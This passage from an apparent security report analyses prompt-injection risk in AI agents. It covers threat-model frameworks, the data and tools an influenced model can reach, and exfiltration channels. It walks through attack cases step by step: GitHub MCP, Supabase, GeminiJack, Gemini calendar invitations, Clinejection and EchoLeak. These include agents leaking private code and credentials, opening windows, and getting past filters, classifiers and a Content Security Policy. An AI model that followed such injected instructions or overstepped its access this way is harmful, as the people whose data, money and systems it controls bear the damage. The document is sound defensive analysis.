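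Some later work uses the broader reading. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) puts "privileged actions" alongside sensitive data in its design for securing agents on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines). The design also matches each property to something an administrator can control, such as network limits for external communication.

Memory is another weak point. An annotated version of Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), includes the question of whether "change state" covers the agent's own internal state. If it doesn't, an agent could read an attacker's page in an [AB] session and save part of it to memory. A later [BC] session could load that memory and act on it. If the developer treated memory as trustworthy, each session would follow the rule, but together they would complete the attack.

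### Toxic flow analysis

A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that leads from an attacker's text to harm. *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, from the security company Snyk, points out that no step in the sequence needs to be malicious, since each tool may be working as its maker intended. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group that Snyk had recently bought, introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025 to find these sequences automatically.

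Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes an analysis that first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools. It notes how trustworthy each tool's output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. The analysis then identifies and scores the sequences that would break security.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* separates two types of toxic flow. A data leak flow needs a tool that returns untrusted content, a tool that reads private data and a tool that can pass information to the attacker. A destructive flow needs only a source of untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. These types correspond closely to the confidentiality and integrity conditions, and keeping them separate avoids the argument over Meta's [B]. But the destructive type is narrower than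 the integrity condition, because it excludes an injection that changed a setting if someone could change the setting back, even if an attacker had used the change in the meantime.

If an agent can call its tools in any order and its context keeps everything they return, an analyst only needs to check whether at least one tool fills each role in the path. This check is simple once the tools are labelled with the correct roles, but labelling them is difficult. Invariant Labs argues that an analyst must instead consider every possible combination of tools, which means 1,023 combinations for ten tools.

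An attack on Cursor in August 2025 showed how a scanner can miss a path. According to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025), Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity found that an attacker could put an injection in a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. In a realistic case, the attacker would only have to email a company's support address to do this. When a developer asked Cursor to work on the ticket, Cursor searched the developer's files for credentials and sent them out in a web request. The injected text got around any instruction to the model about protecting secrets by giving the credentials an innocent name and describing what they looked like.

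The attack was a standard data leak flow, but Snyk's scanner would not have detected it because Cursor read the files and sent the request with its built-in tools. The scanner examined only the MCP servers that users had installed. Snyk has since added an option to scan built-in tools too.

The scanner, which Snyk now calls Agent Scan, finds an agent's configuration files, connects to its MCP servers and retrieves the descriptions of their tools. A description may show that a tool reads files, but it won't normally show whether the folder contains holiday photos or the company's passwords, or which accounts the user's login opens. A clean scan therefore can't show that an agent is safe, and a warning may concern a path to data that nobody would want to steal.

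### OpenAI's three measures of reach

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, starts from the possible damage. It defines three measures, each of which an analyst can read from the graph:

- The reachable surface covers what the agent can read, which systems it can use, what it can do in them and where it can send things. It includes everything that the arrows connect to the context before the analyst considers any controls.
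- The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after security controls take effect. The analyst deletes every arrow that software actually blocks and traces the paths again. A line in the prompt that asks the model not to send data deletes nothing.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. The analyst stops tracing wherever someone or something else has to approve the next step.

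OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can see sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send one on its own. But it has still read the records, and approving replies doesn't stop that data from leaving by another path. If the agent could also open web links, an injection could make it put customer data into a web address without the approver seeing it.

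The three measures also cover mistakes. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Neither of the two conditions applies because there is no attacker, but the maximum completed effect still includes an unwanted contract.

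However, the measures don't depend on who can write into the context. An agent that reads only its owner's notes has the same reachable surface as one with identical tools that also reads anonymous comments. OpenAI's guide includes a separate question about which low-trust inputs can influence the agent. The measures also rely on the approver considering each request, which doesn't happen if a busy employee accepts every one.

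### What each framework misses

The shop's review-reading agent shows how the frameworks differ. It can delete product pages, but it handles no private data and can't send anything outside.

| Framework | Result for the shop's agent | What the framework leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Source-sink analysis | A problem: reviews are a source and deletion is a sink | Whether the agent can reach anything worth stealing |
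| Lethal trifecta | No problem, since there is nothing to steal and no way out | Damage without data theft |
| Rule of Two | A problem only if the live website counts as a sensitive system | A clear test of what is sensitive; paths split between sessions |
| Toxic flow analysis | A destructive flow, if nobody can restore the pages | Reversible changes; facts missing from tool descriptions |
| OpenAI's three measures | The agent can complete the loss of the pages, unless something else must approve deletions | Who can write into the context |

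A developer who used only the trifecta would approve this agent, even though any customer might be able to delete the shop's products by writing a review. The trifecta is still a good quick test for data theft, which is what Willison designed it for, but the integrity condition is a better test for anything that can delete, pay or publish.

The five frameworks barely cover the person who reads the answer. The recruiter's CV screener can do harm without an outbound channel or state-changing tool, because the recruiter reads its verdict and rejects the better candidate. Meta's rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome. That seems reasonable for a restaurant recommendation, but less so for a medical summary or a security report. An analyst can cover these cases by adding the reader to the graph as a node, with arrows to the actions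 they are likely to take on the agent's advice.

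## What data can an influenced model read?

An influenced model can read whatever is already in its context and whatever its tools can fetch. People usually grant tools much more access than any one task needs. The table lists this data from nearest to furthest.

| Layer | Whose permission applies | When the data enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Nobody's, since no further check takes place | It is already there |
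| Uploaded files | The user's, given by uploading them | At upload, or when the model searches the files |
| Past chats | The user's account with the AI service | When the service loads them or the model looks them up |
| Connected mail, calendar and documents | The user's account with the provider | When the model calls a tool, or when the app sends an update |
| Company search | The searching employee's, or a service account's | When a search returns passages |
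| Databases | The role that the tool logs in with | When a query returns rows |
| Credentials in files or environment variables | The computer account that runs the agent | When the model opens the file or prints the variable |

A service account belongs to a program, not a person. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a running program.

### The conversation, uploads and past chats

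The model can read everything in its own context, including the developer's hidden instructions, without calling a tool, so no software can block it from doing so.

Uploaded files are nearly as exposed. Willison (2024), in *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration*, describes an attack Johann Rehberger found on NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about a user's stored documents. One document containing an injection could make the chatbot put private data from the other documents into an outside web address and load an image from it. The user had uploaded all the documents, so the chatbot didn't need any extra permission.

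Past chats belong to the user's account with the AI service, and they can contain data from other layers. According to OpenAI's help pages, if a user has turned on memory, ChatGPT may use information from a connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive account for personalisation. A detail from an email could therefore turn up in a later chat unrelated to email.

### Connected accounts

When a user connects an account, the assistant reads it as that user. For SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing company documents, OpenAI lists a permission that lets ChatGPT read any file the signed-in user can open. Microsoft also has a permission that covers only selected sites, but ChatGPT's live SharePoint search doesn't support it. An administrator can instead give ChatGPT a list of allowed sites, but that limit depends on OpenAI's software rather than on the login itself.

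Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the employee's own permissions, which Microsoft presents as a way to contain prompt injection because the attacker can reach only what the employee can. This does limit an attack, since an injection in an intern's inbox can't expose the board's files. But most office workers can open far more than any one request requires, including files that a colleague once shared too widely. An influenced model could find such files with one search for "salary", even though the employee might never come across them. Microsoft's own guide recommends tools for finding overshared files.

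Data usually enters the context only when the model retrieves it. OpenAI says ChatGPT processes only the snippets it retrieves from a connected file. This reduces accidental exposure, but an influenced model can keep searching. Data can also arrive without the model retrieving it. For instance, OpenAI lets users set a conversation to receive new messages from a Slack channel, and any of those messages could contain an injection.

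A product can reach more data as its users connect more applications to it. The Reprompt demonstration targeted only a few personal details. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a later Varonis finding that an attacker could use a crafted link to take data from connected applications. Microsoft patched that flaw in August 2026.

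### The GitHub case: from a public issue to private code

GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. The researchers put an injection in an issue they posted on the public repository.

They then played the account's owner and asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues. The model read the injected text, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public repository. The pull request, which anyone could read, included the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

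Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private repositories because GitHub's MCP server works on the user's account. The attack didn't need a bug in the server. The task needed access to only one public repository. A commenter in the discussion thread *GitHub MCP exploited* noted that GitHub can issue an access token (a string that a program presents in place of a password) for a single repository. With such a token, the model would have had no private code to read, even if it followed the injected instructions.

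Invariant Labs says that fixed token permissions often restrict an agent too much. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own product enforces. Under this rule, the agent would still have read the malicious issue, but it would have been blocked from opening a private repository. The owner could still use the agent on private code in another session, but not for a task that involved two repositories at once.

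### Company search and GeminiJack

A company search assistant finds passages relevant to an employee's question and adds them to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It may search an index built in advance or query each application live. According to *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's forum, live queries require the user's own login, while index searches rely on matching each user to the people named in the source's permissions.

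That matching can fail. Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources* says that search results include only documents the employee may open. For data from Cloud Storage or BigQuery, two of Google's storage services, this holds only if an administrator supplies a list of permitted readers and turns on access control. In a forum thread, *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a customer reports that a test user without permission to open a BigQuery table could read all of it through the Gemini Enterprise app. A reply explains that the app read the table with its own service account. This is only one report, but it is consistent with Google's instructions. In such a setup, an injection could reach data that the employee couldn't, and Microsoft's argument about containment would no longer apply.

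GeminiJack worked without any such mistake. Noma Security, which sells security for AI systems, found the flaw in Gemini Enterprise in June 2025 and published it that December. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes how it worked:

1. An outsider shared a Google Doc with someone at the company. It contained an injection to search for sensitive terms and put the results in the address of an image on the attacker's server.
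2. An employee asked Gemini an ordinary question, for instance about budgets.
3. The search returned the outsider's document because it seemed relevant. Gemini then followed the injection and searched the company's connected mail, calendars and documents.
4. Gemini included the image in its reply, and the employee's browser sent the data to the attacker by trying to load it.

The employee didn't have to open the document or click anything, and still got an answer to the original question. The search terms could have included "confidential" or "API key", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate.

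Paganini (2025) writes in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* that one injection could have taken years of email and entire document repositories. Gemini Enterprise's search may well have had access to that much data, but sending it all out would presumably have taken many requests, because a web address holds a limited amount of text.

Gemini could reach so much data because administrators chose the data sources in advance and it then had what Noma calls "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries". A question about budgets could therefore trigger a search of the mail, even though the finance documents alone would have been enough to answer it. The customer in the BigQuery thread suggested narrowing access in a similar way, with a separate app for each department, each with its own sources. That would have kept mail and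 calendars out of reach, but the budget documents would still have been exposed because the question required them.

Google separated Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same flaw, from Gemini Enterprise and changed how both retrieve data. It hasn't disclosed the technical details, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, so outsiders can't tell whether the model can now retrieve less data for a single question.

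### Databases and the Supabase case

A database tool logs in under a role, which is a named set of permissions. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, offers row-level security, which is rules about which rows of a table each role may see. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that General Analysis demonstrated on a customer support system built on Supabase.

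The security vendor Pomerium describes three roles in the demonstration. Customers could create only their own tickets and messages. Human support staff could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer used Cursor, connected through Supabase's MCP server as service_role, a database role exempt from row-level security.

A customer filed a ticket containing an injection, and the developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets. The injection was an instruction to read a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for connecting to other services, and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The customer could then read the tokens in the ticket.

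Supabase disputed parts of this account in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), saying that row-level security remained fully enforced and that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also acknowledged that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible because row-level security was in force but the agent's role was exempt from it.

The database's access rules permitted all of the agent's queries, since the developer was allowed to read both tables and write to one. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) argue in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* that this kind of access control isn't enough for agents because it doesn't track how data flows. A rule about data flow could stop the contents of the token table from ending up in a customer's ticket, even if the same role is allowed to use both.

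The human support role would have been enough for the developer's request. With it, Cursor could have listed the tickets and even replied to them, but it couldn't have read the token table. It could still have read other customers' tickets.

The server's optional restrictions address the problem less well. Read-only mode would have stopped the model from writing the tokens into the ticket, as Willison notes, but the model could still have read them and sent them out through another tool. Limiting the server to one project wouldn't have helped, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database. Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers, but it concedes that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database.

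### Credentials that lead to other systems

The tokens in the Supabase case were more useful to an attacker than ordinary records such as a customer list, because an attacker can use a working token from their own computer. The agent's approval prompts and network limits don't apply there. Closing the agent's session doesn't end the access, which usually lasts until the token expires or someone revokes it.

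Suppose a coding agent can read only one project folder and has no cloud tools. If the folder contains a settings file with a key to the company's cloud storage, an attacker who extracts the key through an injection can also access the storage, which may contain more keys. An analyst should therefore add to the graph everything that a readable credential opens, even if the agent has no tool for accessing it. OpenAI suggests starting a threat model with the agent's credentials and asking which services would be affected if someone stole one.

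Developers often store keys in settings files or environment variables to keep them out of shared code. Supabase's instructions for connecting its MCP server to an automated build system use an environment variable for the server's access token. But an agent that can run commands under the same account can often print that variable. The attack on Cursor through a Jira ticket also depended on credentials in the developer's files.

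A separate credential manager can use a key on the agent's behalf without putting the key in the model's context, an approach OpenAI also recommends. The model then can't reveal the key, but an injection could still make it misuse any connection the key opens.

### Why access is wider than the task

Most permission systems record what each account may access, but not what task the user has assigned. If Ana asks her assistant for Tuesday's meeting notes, the system can check that she may open the folder, but not that her request was limited to those notes. OpenAI's guide likewise says that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without authorising everything the agent could do there.

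The person who sets up an assistant also can't foresee what people will ask it. Users complain when permissions are too narrow and their requests fail, but nobody notices permissions that are too broad until there is an attack. A service account is a further problem because it needs access to whatever any of its users might need.

Sometimes users can't grant narrower access. For one way of connecting its server, Supabase tells users to grant write access to every available category of permission, because the server doesn't yet support finer ones. Where narrower settings exist, they may restrict only one way of reaching the data. OpenAI warns that limits on what ChatGPT can do in a connected app don't necessarily apply to data already copied from that app.

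### Does an agent with no connected accounts have anything to lose?

An agent with no connected accounts can still hold data worth stealing, because people paste contracts, medical results and unpublished work into ordinary chats. It exposes less than an agent with access to a company's mail, but the NotebookLM attack needed only the documents that the user had uploaded.

The service may also hold information about the user. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports a prompt injection flaw that could make Google's Gemini leak a user's saved information and location. Google fixed the flaw in June 2025.

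The argument is weakest for a coding agent on a user's laptop. The agent may have no connected accounts in its settings and still be able to read files and keys that give access to the user's accounts elsewhere.

A new session with no files, memory or tools has no private data for an injection to expose, as long as the developer's instructions contain no secrets and the user types nothing private. The injection could still spoil the answer.

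## What can an influenced model do with its tools?

An influenced model can take any action its tools allow, unless something outside the model blocks it. Some tools only read data, but others let the model delete files, send messages, move money or open a physical window. How much harm an action does depends partly on whether anyone can undo it.

### Tools sorted by effect

| What the tool does | How an attacker might misuse it | Can someone undo it? |
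|---|---|---|
| Reads | Open a private contract | There is nothing to undo, but nobody can recall the data once it leaves |
| Writes or deletes | Delete a meeting or overwrite a file | Usually, if the service keeps backups or old versions |
| Sends | Email a customer in the user's name | No, though the user can send a correction |
| Pays | Refund money to the attacker's account | Sometimes, if the bank acts in time; rarely with cryptocurrency |
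| Controls a device | Open a window or turn on a boiler | The device is easy to reset, but a burglary isn't |
| Runs code | Install a program | It depends on what the code did |
| Changes permissions | Share a folder with an outsider, or turn off approval prompts | The setting is easy to restore, but not what someone did in the meantime |

Someone also has to notice the change in time to undo it. A deleted meeting is easy to restore, but restoring it doesn't help if the owner finds out after the meeting has ended.

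Irreversible actions seem to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Claude made these classifications. The sample covers one provider and gives extra weight to work with many small steps, such as repeated file edits.

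The 0.8% figure is weak evidence about the harm from an injection because it covers calls that agents made for their users. An attacker would choose the most useful call available and might need only one.

Agents increasingly have tools that change things. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available MCP tools into those that read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some make financial transactions or manage permissions for a whole workplace.

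### Changing the tool or changing the value

In a control-flow attack, the attacker changes which tools the agent calls. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of some emails, one of which contains an injection that makes the agent send money. Summarising email doesn't require a payment tool, so the developer could prevent this attack by leaving that tool out.

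In a data-flow attack, the agent calls the right tool with a value that the attacker chose. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to fetch a supplier's invoice and save the details. An attacker has put their own bank account number on the invoice. When the user asks the agent to pay it the next day, the agent correctly uses the payment tool but sends the money to the attacker.

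Limiting the tool list doesn't help here because the task needs the payment tool. A log of the agent's tool calls would also look normal to anyone who checked only the tool names.

The false invoice doesn't have to contain an instruction. If it contains only a wrong account number, the model does what the user asked, so this arguably isn't prompt injection. It is closer to ordinary invoice fraud, which also works on people. He et al. exclude cases in which the user lets outside content fully determine an action or an important value, such as asking an agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. Girrens and Wang include attacks that use false values because the harm is the same.

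The broader definition is more useful for assessing an agent, because the company loses the money whether the invoice contained a hidden command or just a false number. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss the false number, but software could compare the account number with the one the company has on file for Acme.

### What agent frameworks check

Developers often build agents with a framework, ready-made software that runs the loop and carries out the model's tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three products to see whether they check the values in a tool call. The products were LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

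A product failed if its default settings lacked a check with all of these features:

- It examines the actual values in each call, such as the amount and the recipient, before the call takes effect.
- It uses fixed rules, not a model's judgement.
- It blocks the call if no rule allows it or if the check itself breaks down.

All three products failed. They limit which tools an agent has (Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating), but none checks by default whether a particular call is allowed.

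| Product | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, in common cases, that the input has the right form | Any rule about values; developers can add human approval |
| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | Any rule about values; the maker of a tool can add human approval |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | That the action is on a fixed list and within the scope of the Stripe key | Any rule about the amount, customer or payment in a particular call |

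Checking the format of the input can catch an account number with a missing digit but not an attacker's account number, which is as well formed as the right one.

Mellafe Zuvic then built a demonstration in LangChain with a simulated shop. He supplied a fixed tool call, rather than using a live model, to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried out the call, and a similar test in LlamaIndex had the same result. The demonstration shows what happens after a model has been steered, but not how often models are steered.

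One researcher tested 27 models and counted how often they attempted an unauthorised call. The 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. Individual rates ranged from 100% for GPT-4o mini to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The injection's wording also mattered. Mistral Large attempted the call in 3% of trials with a crude injection, but in 46% when the text presented the action as a necessary part of the user's task. The researcher wrote the scenarios himself, they were short, and he gives no margin of error for the two group averages.

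Mellafe Zuvic also presents his own solution, ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if the tool and the values passed to it are on approved lists and any payment is below a ceiling. Some calls also need a code that prevents accidental repeats. ScopeGate blocked the change to the payout account because the attacker's account wasn't on the shop's list.

The approved lists have to come from a source the model can't influence. If the agent could add an account to a list after reading an invoice, an injection in the invoice could get it to add the attacker's account.

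In testing, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. The tool's own author ran these tests, and they were small. An early version allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers never treat as greater than a limit.

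The audit doesn't show a bug in the three products, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that it does. He examined only public code, so he can't rule out further checks on Stripe's servers. A framework also has no built-in list of the accounts a shop has approved, so the developer has to supply one. But the framework could block a payment tool until the developer sets a rule for it. With the current defaults, a developer who overlooks the problem has no protection.

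### Why a short tool list can mislead

Checking values works best when a tool has a few clearly defined inputs. A shell, which runs commands on a computer, takes a single input that can contain almost any program. A list of approved accounts doesn't stop a shell command that contacts the bank directly with a key from the settings file.

Stein uses Google Drive to show how different tools can give access to the same data. ChatGPT can reach a user's Drive files through a dedicated Google Drive tool, a browser logged in as the user, or a tool that runs code with the right access tokens. Removing the Google Drive tool therefore does little to block access if ChatGPT still has a logged-in browser.

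An agent with only a browser can be more dangerous than one with twenty tools that each look up one kind of record. If the user is logged in to email, a bank and the company's payroll system, the agent can use the browser to do much of what the user can do in all three. Stein found that general-purpose tools such as browsers drove the growth in action tools.

For an agent with a shell or a browser, the analyst should start with the logged-in accounts, the credentials on the computer and the systems it can reach over the network, rather than the tool list.

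### Calendar invitations that opened windows

A tool for opening links can also trigger actions in other apps. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used such a tool in Google's Gemini assistant to start a Zoom call on a phone, and used other tools to control devices in a home. They ran all the tests on their own accounts.

The attack on a home worked like this:

1. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with an injection in its title. This required only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation.
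2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini's calendar component fetched the titles.
3. The component passed them to the main model, which can call on the other components. The injection told the model to wait for an ordinary word such as "thanks".
4. When the victim thanked Gemini, the main model used the Google Home component to open a window.

Google had tried to prevent one component from misusing another by not letting components start each other and by giving each its own private context. But the calendar component still had to give its results to the main model, which had permission to start Google Home.

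The researchers used the same method to turn on a boiler and lights and to delete a calendar event. On Android phones, they could also open a web page that revealed the user's approximate location, download a file, or stream video of the user through Zoom. Gemini didn't need permission to use the camera because Zoom already had it.

They rated 14 scenarios by combining impact with likelihood:

| Rating | Scenarios |
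|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

The paper says that 73% of the threats were rated high to critical, but the ratings it lists give 10 out of 14, or 71%. It also says that the researchers demonstrated all 14, but it describes phishing and the worm as things an attacker could do with the same technique, and for disinformation it relies on someone else's earlier demonstration.

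The impact score is the highest of four scores, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. The operations score depends on how easily someone can reverse the action, so opening a window is rated minor for operations. It is rated severe for safety because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy because someone could photograph the user at home. The privacy argument seems far-fetched, and without it the overall rating would have been very high instead of critical.

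Thirteen of the 14 scenarios have a likelihood score of "very likely", which means that the attack is easy to attempt. The score covers the equipment, skill, knowledge and preparation an attacker needs, how often there is an opportunity and what the user has to do. It doesn't cover how often Gemini follows the injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which re-examined the Zoom attack, notes that the injection can take effect when the user asks about their calendar, but isn't guaranteed to.

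Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Before the paper came out, Google added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injections. The researchers estimate that a set of defences they recommend would reduce every threat to medium risk or below. They based this on their judgement of how much harder the attacks would become, and didn't repeat the attacks against those defences. They lowered only the likelihood of each attack in their estimate, because an attack that got through would do the same damage.

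### From an issue title to a software release

The Gemini attacks were demonstrations, but a 2026 case ended with someone publishing an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. Cline's developers use GitHub to build and release it. In December 2025, they added an automated job in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue.

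The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) made the flaw public in *Clinejection*. Claude had tools for reading and editing files, searching the web and running shell commands. The job's GitHub permissions were much narrower, allowing it to read the code and write to issues but not to change the code or publish a release.

The shell gave an attacker a way around those limits through the cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that jobs don't have to download them again. All the main jobs in Cline's repository shared one cache, including the job that published a test version every night. Khan described the path from an issue to a release:

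1. The attacker opens an issue with an injection in its title. It makes Claude install a package, which runs the attacker's code.
2. The code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, so GitHub deletes the older files. The attacker then puts malicious files in their place.
3. The nightly job loads the malicious files, which steal the credentials it uses to publish.
4. The attacker uses the credentials to publish their own version of Cline.

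Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran the code in every attempt. The stolen credentials would have worked for both the main product and the test versions, because two of the three stores that distribute Cline link credentials to a publisher instead of a single product, and the third, npm, uses the same package for both.

An analyst who looked only at the job's GitHub permissions would have missed this path. The graph shows the path only if it includes arrows from the shell to the cache and from the cache to the nightly job.

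Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, but Cline didn't act until he published it on February 9. According to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used the exposed credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

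The damage was small. The only change in the unauthorised version was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. That version was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected. An attacker could have used the same credential to publish malware, which would have run on developers' computers with access to their files and keys.

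It is less certain that the person who published the release got the credential through an injection. Khan found signs of cache tampering but called the way in "unclear", with the issue-reading job as the most obvious route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate analysis, concludes that someone found Khan's test repository before he published his findings and used his method to steal the credentials on January 27. Cline's account confirms that the path existed and that someone misused the credential, but doesn't trace the theft.

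Cline published a corrected version of the release and cancelled the right credential, but users who had installed version 2.3.0 still had to remove OpenClaw themselves. Cline has since stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Rizwan compares the original setup to giving every GitHub user access to a shell.

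Cline's setup wasn't unusual. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that researchers stole keys through GitHub agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub itself. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes further attacks on vendors' own repositories with default settings. Elad Meged, who carried out the later attacks, says secrets leak when separate decisions combine: the software approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the output by default.

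## By what channels can data leave?

Data can leave through anything that an influenced model can affect and an attacker can observe. This includes an email to the attacker, an entry in a web server's log, or a new event in a shared calendar. Data sent to an outside server is no use to an attacker who can't see what arrived. For each action an agent can take, the analyst should ask who could see that it happened and what they could learn from it.

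### The main channels

| Channel | How the data leaves | When the attacker gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The agent sends an email or chat message | When the agent sends it |
| Web requests | The agent opens a web address that contains the data | When the agent opens the address |
| Images | The reply includes an image whose address contains the data, and the user's app requests the image | When the reply appears on screen |
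| Link previews | The agent posts a link in a messaging app, and the app fetches the page to show a preview | When the agent posts the link |
| Clickable links | The reply includes a link whose address contains the data | When the user clicks, if they do |
| Shared places | The agent writes the data into a ticket, pull request, calendar event or file | When the attacker looks there |
| Approved services | The agent sends the data to a permitted site where the attacker also has an account | When the attacker checks the account |

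Four of these channels work because a web address can hold data as well as a destination. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening an address sends the full address to the website, and that websites commonly log the addresses people request. An attacker who owns the site can get the data by reading the log.

Images are a common channel because the user's app requests them without a click, as in the GeminiJack attack. Chatbots can include images in their replies by using Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. Johann Rehberger, who found the NotebookLM attack, reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May, and OpenAI added a first, partial check in December, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's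 blog, Embrace The Red. He counts dozens of similar flaws in AI products since then.

In messaging apps, link previews can send data out without anyone clicking the link. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* gives the example of using OpenClaw, the open-source agent from the Cline case, through Telegram. By default, Telegram fetches a preview of any link in OpenClaw's messages, and the request delivers the data in the link. Slack also shows previews, but developers can turn them off for messages their own apps post, as Willison notes.

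A message can leak data even when the attacker isn't the recipient. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison describes an attack in which such an email contained an image from an outside server, and opening the email sent the attacker the data in the image's address. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login, so the address only needed to contain one of these links for the attacker to get the whole file.

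The easiest channel to overlook is a shared place, one that the model can write to and an attacker can read. The GitHub attack used a public pull request, and the Supabase attack used the customer's own support ticket. The Hacker News quotes the security company Praetorian as warning that any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to is "a potential exfiltration channel". An analyst can list all of these places, then cross out the ones that no attacker can read.

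### EchoLeak: one email and a trusted domain

In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee a single email and get Copilot to leak data from the employee's session, without the employee clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) and Willison describe several protections that the attack had to pass:

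1. A classifier checked incoming text for injections. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier missed it.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its replies. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown but not a less common one.
3. Copilot also removed outside images, and that filter had the same gap.
4. The browser refused to load images from domains that Microsoft hadn't approved. It did this by following a Content Security Policy, a list that a web application gives the browser of the places it may load content from. One approved Microsoft Teams domain hosted a service that would fetch any address given to it.

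The browser therefore requested the image from Microsoft, and Microsoft's server passed the request on to the attacker with the data still in the address. Microsoft published an advisory in June 2025 and has fixed the flaw. Analysts at the time found no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

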